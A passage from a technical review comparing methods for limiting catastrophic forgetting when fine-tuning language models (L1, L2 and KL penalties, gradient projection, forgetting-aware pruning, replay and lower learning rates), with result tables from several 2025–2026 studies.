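| KL penalty, strength 0.1 | 96.5 | −95.3 |
| KL penalty, strength 1 | 96.4 | −98.0 |
| Constant learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 98.8 | −53.8 |
| Lowest six layers frozen | −2.5 | −11.4 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 12.0 | −27.1 |

The L2 penalty gave a usable trade-off. At its strongest, it removed nearly as much forgetting as the higher ε, but it also removed about a seventh of the learning. The pattern was similar for OLMo-2-1B in a longer run that also included 1 per cent replay. In that run, the L2 penalty with λ = 10 removed 42.0 per cent of the forgetting and 3.1 per cent of the learning, while the higher ε removed 58.3 per cent of the forgetting without reducing learning.

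The KL penalty stopped nearly all learning, even though KL divergence was the best predictor of forgetting in the digit experiment. A measure that predicts forgetting well may not work well as a penalty. Han and colleagues applied the penalty to the Korean text, where the purpose of training was to change the model's predictions. In RLHF, the starting model already gives reasonable probabilities to many good responses, so a KL penalty need not conflict so directly with the task. They also didn't try strengths below 0.1, so a much weaker KL penalty might have done better.

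How the L2 penalty was added may matter too. The strengths of 10 to 100 suggest the decoupled form, which applies the pull after Adam's division. In the coupled form, a weight with task gradient g settles at a distance of |g|/λ from its starting value. With λ = 0.001, a rare-token weight with a gradient of 5 × 10⁻⁸ would settle only 0.00005 away, while a weight in the body with a steady gradient of 10⁻⁵ could move by 0.01. By this rough calculation, the coupled form would hold the rare-token embeddings in place and leave the body almost free, much like the higher ε, so the results in the table probably don't apply to the coupled form.

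### Blocking directions instead of limiting distance

Some changes to the weights affect the old abilities and others don't, so a training method could block only the harmful ones. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, do this by editing the gradient. Every few steps they compute the gradient of the loss on small sets of general data. From each gradient of the safety training, they then subtract the part that lies along those general directions:

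g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg)

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the general gradients. A step along −g̃ leaves the general losses unchanged to first order.

In the two-weight example with h = (4, 1), d = (1, 1) and f = (1, 9), suppose both weights have moved by 0.1. The new-task gradient is then (−3.6, −0.9) and the forgetting gradient is (0.1, 0.9). Removing the new-task gradient's component along the forgetting gradient leaves about (−3.46, 0.38). The next step moves the first weight further towards its best value for the new task and the second slightly back towards its start. An L2 penalty would pull equally on both weights, because both have moved equally far.

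The general gradients have to be recomputed regularly during training. In the example, the forgetting gradient is zero at θ₀ and becomes nonzero only once the weights have moved. Sun and colleagues found something similar when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO. Plain DPO lowered the model's score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, from 3.33 to 1.57 per cent. The score fell to 1.50 per cent when they computed the general directions only once, but was 3.35 per cent when they updated them every five steps.

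The next table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. Higher is better in every column. StrongReject and WildChat measure safe responses to harmful requests, and IFEval measures instruction following.

| Model | StrongReject | WildChat | IFEval | SimpleQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 56.59 | 15.80 | 67.28 | 1.90 | 71.07 |
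| Safety training alone | 99.87 | 59.40 | 43.25 | 0.28 | 69.00 |
| With model averaging | 83.29 | 36.00 | 62.11 | 1.04 | 70.21 |
| With general data mixed in | 75.73 | 17.60 | 59.15 | 4.05 | 66.71 |
| With gradient projection | 94.48 | 45.80 | 57.67 | 3.28 | 70.00 |

Projection recovered 14 of the 24 points lost on IFEval but worsened the StrongReject result by about 5 points. Averaging recovered 19 points on IFEval but worsened StrongReject by nearly 17. Each method is reported at only one setting.

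Sun and colleagues report an average gain over ten benchmarks, which rises from 19.74 to 32.98 per cent with projection. The average is of relative changes, so a benchmark with a very low starting score has a large influence. The rise on SimpleQA from 0.28 to 3.28 per cent contributes 15.8 points, more than the entire 13.24-point difference. Without SimpleQA, safety training alone would have the higher average, so the individual scores are a better guide than the summary.

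In one supervised run, projection took 2 hours 56 minutes, plain training took 1 hour 49 minutes, and training with general data mixed in took 4 hours 5 minutes. The main comparison doesn't include an L1 or L2 penalty. Unlike those penalties, projection needs examples of the abilities to protect, though 100 to 200 per direction gave much of the benefit.

### Sparse updates and what they mean for L1

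Mukherjee and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning fine-tunes small subnetworks, making sparse updates, while supervised fine-tuning makes dense ones. An L1 penalty would seem a natural fit for RLHF if reinforcement learning needed to change only a few weights. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this and traced the sparsity in their own runs to bfloat16 rounding, which erased many of the small updates. When they repeated the training in 32 bits, the sparsity disappeared and the models performed identically.

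A large share of unchanged weights is therefore weak evidence that L1 suits the task, since it may only show that many updates were small. The identical performance also suggests that those small updates neither helped nor hurt much. If so, an L1 penalty just strong enough to remove them would barely affect performance or forgetting. To reduce forgetting, it would have to shrink the larger changes too.

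Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on two language tasks, then reset the smallest weight changes to zero. Accuracy on the new tasks held up even when they reset 90 per cent of the changes, but general abilities were still badly damaged. General abilities recovered only when they reset more than 90 per cent, and then accuracy on the new tasks fell. The largest tenth of the changes therefore accounted for most of the new skill and much of the damage.

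Their solution was to take the starting size of each weight into account. For each change they compute a score

S = |δ| − m · |δ|/|θ₀| = |δ| (1 − m/|θ₀|)

where m is the average absolute value of the starting weights in the same matrix. They keep the changes with the highest scores and reset the others. With m = 0.02, a change of 0.001 scores 0.0005 in a weight that started at 0.04, but −0.001 in one that started at 0.01. L1 treats the two changes alike, while the score favours the one that is smaller relative to its weight.

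### L1 as a baseline

Huang and colleagues included L1 regularisation in their comparison. Each cell in the table gives Llama-3-8B's general ability, then its score on the new task, both in per cent. General ability is the average score across C-Eval (Chinese exam questions), GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU and HumanEval.

| Method | RTE | WikiQA | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62.04 / 81.9 | 62.04 / 91.3 | 62.04 / 51.9 |
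| Full fine-tuning | 14.03 / 89.0 | 12.42 / 96.6 | 17.09 / 82.0 |
| L1 | 56.16 / 84.3 | 57.97 / 94.5 | 59.04 / 73.7 |
| Model averaging | 43.32 / 88.9 | 12.59 / 95.8 | 50.45 / 83.0 |
| LoRA | 62.04 / 86.6 | 61.96 / 95.5 | 61.37 / 81.0 |
| Forgetting-aware pruning | 62.42 / 89.7 | 62.85 / 96.4 | 61.78 / 82.4 |

On a fourth task, the reading-comprehension test SQuAD, the L1 model scored 53.77 per cent on general ability and 56.5 on the new task, compared with 15.56 and 64.6 after full fine-tuning. Across the four tasks, L1 prevented 82 to 93 per cent of the loss in general ability and kept 34 to 72 per cent of the gain on the new task. With Qwen2-7B, general ability fell by 4 to 11 points under L1, compared with 56 to 61 under full fine-tuning.

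These are large effects, so L1 can clearly protect an 8-billion-weight model. But LoRA and the pruning method did better on both counts in all three columns of the table.

L1 also kept more general ability than model averaging, the reverse of what the RLHF comparison might suggest. But averaging can produce any mix of the starting and fine-tuned weights, including the starting model, and the WikiQA result of 12.59 looks like it came from a mix that was almost entirely fine-tuned weights. The table has only one setting per method, so it can't show which method has the better trade-off curve.

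Some of the damage may again be a matter of format. Full fine-tuning on any of the four tasks reduced the HumanEval score to zero, but a model that has learned to reply with a short label may stop writing code even if it still can. L1's higher score would then partly reflect that the model still responds with code, as well as that it is still able to write it.

Resetting weights after training doesn't always work well. Han and colleagues tried undoing the shared drift in the embeddings of tokens that were absent from the new text, but this reversed less than 5 per cent of the forgetting. When they instead removed the rest of the change in those embeddings, forgetting on Korean rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4, because that part had been compensating for the drift. A penalty may have an advantage over selective repairs afterwards because it acts while the weights are still adjusting to one another.

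### L2 towards the initial LoRA weights

In *When Synthetic Data Hurts*, Murtaza, Nie and colleagues (2026) tested an L2 penalty alongside EWC on a search model. The model had to find the right instructions for an AI agent among 34,396 "skills", short written procedures for jobs such as analysing a spreadsheet. They fine-tuned Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B with LoRA on mostly synthetic examples, then measured recall, the share of correct skills that appeared in the top ten results.

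Two other methods restricted outputs. Learning without Forgetting used a KL penalty on the model's rankings, and the embedding anchor penalised changes in the vectors that represent the skills. The table shows the results on the full training mix:

| Method | SkillsBench, 21 real tasks | Synthetic, 2,414 tasks | Terminal-Bench 2, 10 real tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.5486 | 0.5337 | 0.8500 |
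| Aggressive LoRA, rank 16 | 0.507 | 0.577 | 0.650 |
| Aggressive LoRA, rank 32 | 0.498 | 0.566 | 0.700 |
| L2 towards initial LoRA weights | 0.540 | 0.6076 | 0.8500 |
| EWC | 0.540 | 0.6067 | 0.8500 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 0.540 | 0.6077 | 0.8500 |
| Embedding anchor | 0.540 | 0.6083 | 0.8500 |

All four penalised models learned more than the aggressive ones and forgot almost nothing. But the penalised runs also used rank 8, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and LoRA only in the attention blocks. Any of these changes could explain the improvement. The four penalised models had nearly identical results, which suggests that these changes mattered more than the penalties. Murtaza and colleagues also found, with the embedding anchor, that rank had a large effect and penalty strength a minor one.

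The L2 penalty may have been very weak. Murtaza and colleagues divide it by the number of trainable weights, P, so its gradient for one weight is 2λδ/P. With 2 million trainable weights and λ = 1, a change of δ = 0.01 produces a gradient of 10⁻⁸. They also divide their EWC penalty by P. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether importance weights improve on plain L2, or whether either penalty helped.

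### Lower learning rates and replay

A lower learning rate is an alternative that needs no stored copy of θ₀ and no extra computation. Like early stopping, it acts much like a weak L2 penalty. The runs by Han and colleagues allow a rough comparison with an explicit L2 penalty. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on Korean, without any penalty, reducing the peak learning rate from 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ cut forgetting by 78 per cent, from 0.629 to 0.137, and learning by 15 per cent, from 0.376 to 0.319 (both in units of loss). Adding the strongest L2 penalty at the lower rate removed 64 per cent of the remaining forgetting and also reduced learning by about 15 per cent.

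Lowering the learning rate was therefore the better first step, and adding the penalty afterwards still helped. But lowering the rate much further, to a constant 3 × 10⁻⁶, lost over half of the learning. A fair test of a penalty should tune the learning rate for both the penalised and the unpenalised run. Otherwise, the penalty may appear to produce a gain that a lower learning rate alone would have given.

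Replay can also take little compute if a small amount is enough. Mixing in 1 per cent replay removed 28 per cent of the forgetting for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 38 per cent for OLMo-2-1B. Combined with a higher ε in the output layer, it removed 80 and 74 per cent respectively. Sun and colleagues used a much larger amount of general data, which raised training tokens from 4 million to 25 million and weakened the safety training. A developer without suitable old text could generate some with the starting model, but neither comparison includes this.

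### Current practice

RLHF still mainly limits changes in outputs. He, Qu and colleagues describe two standard restrictions in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*. A KL penalty towards the instruction-tuned model discourages the model from exploiting errors in the reward. Ratio clipping keeps each update close to the current model by limiting the gain from changing a response's probability. They propose a single objective that combines the two aims, and report better alignment and stability than with standard RLHF.

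None of these 2025 and 2026 studies identifies a published recipe for post-training a large model with an L1 or L2 penalty towards the starting weights. They use the penalties only as experimental baselines, outside RLHF and on models of up to 8 billion weights. Developers don't always publish their full training settings, so some may use such a penalty without saying so.
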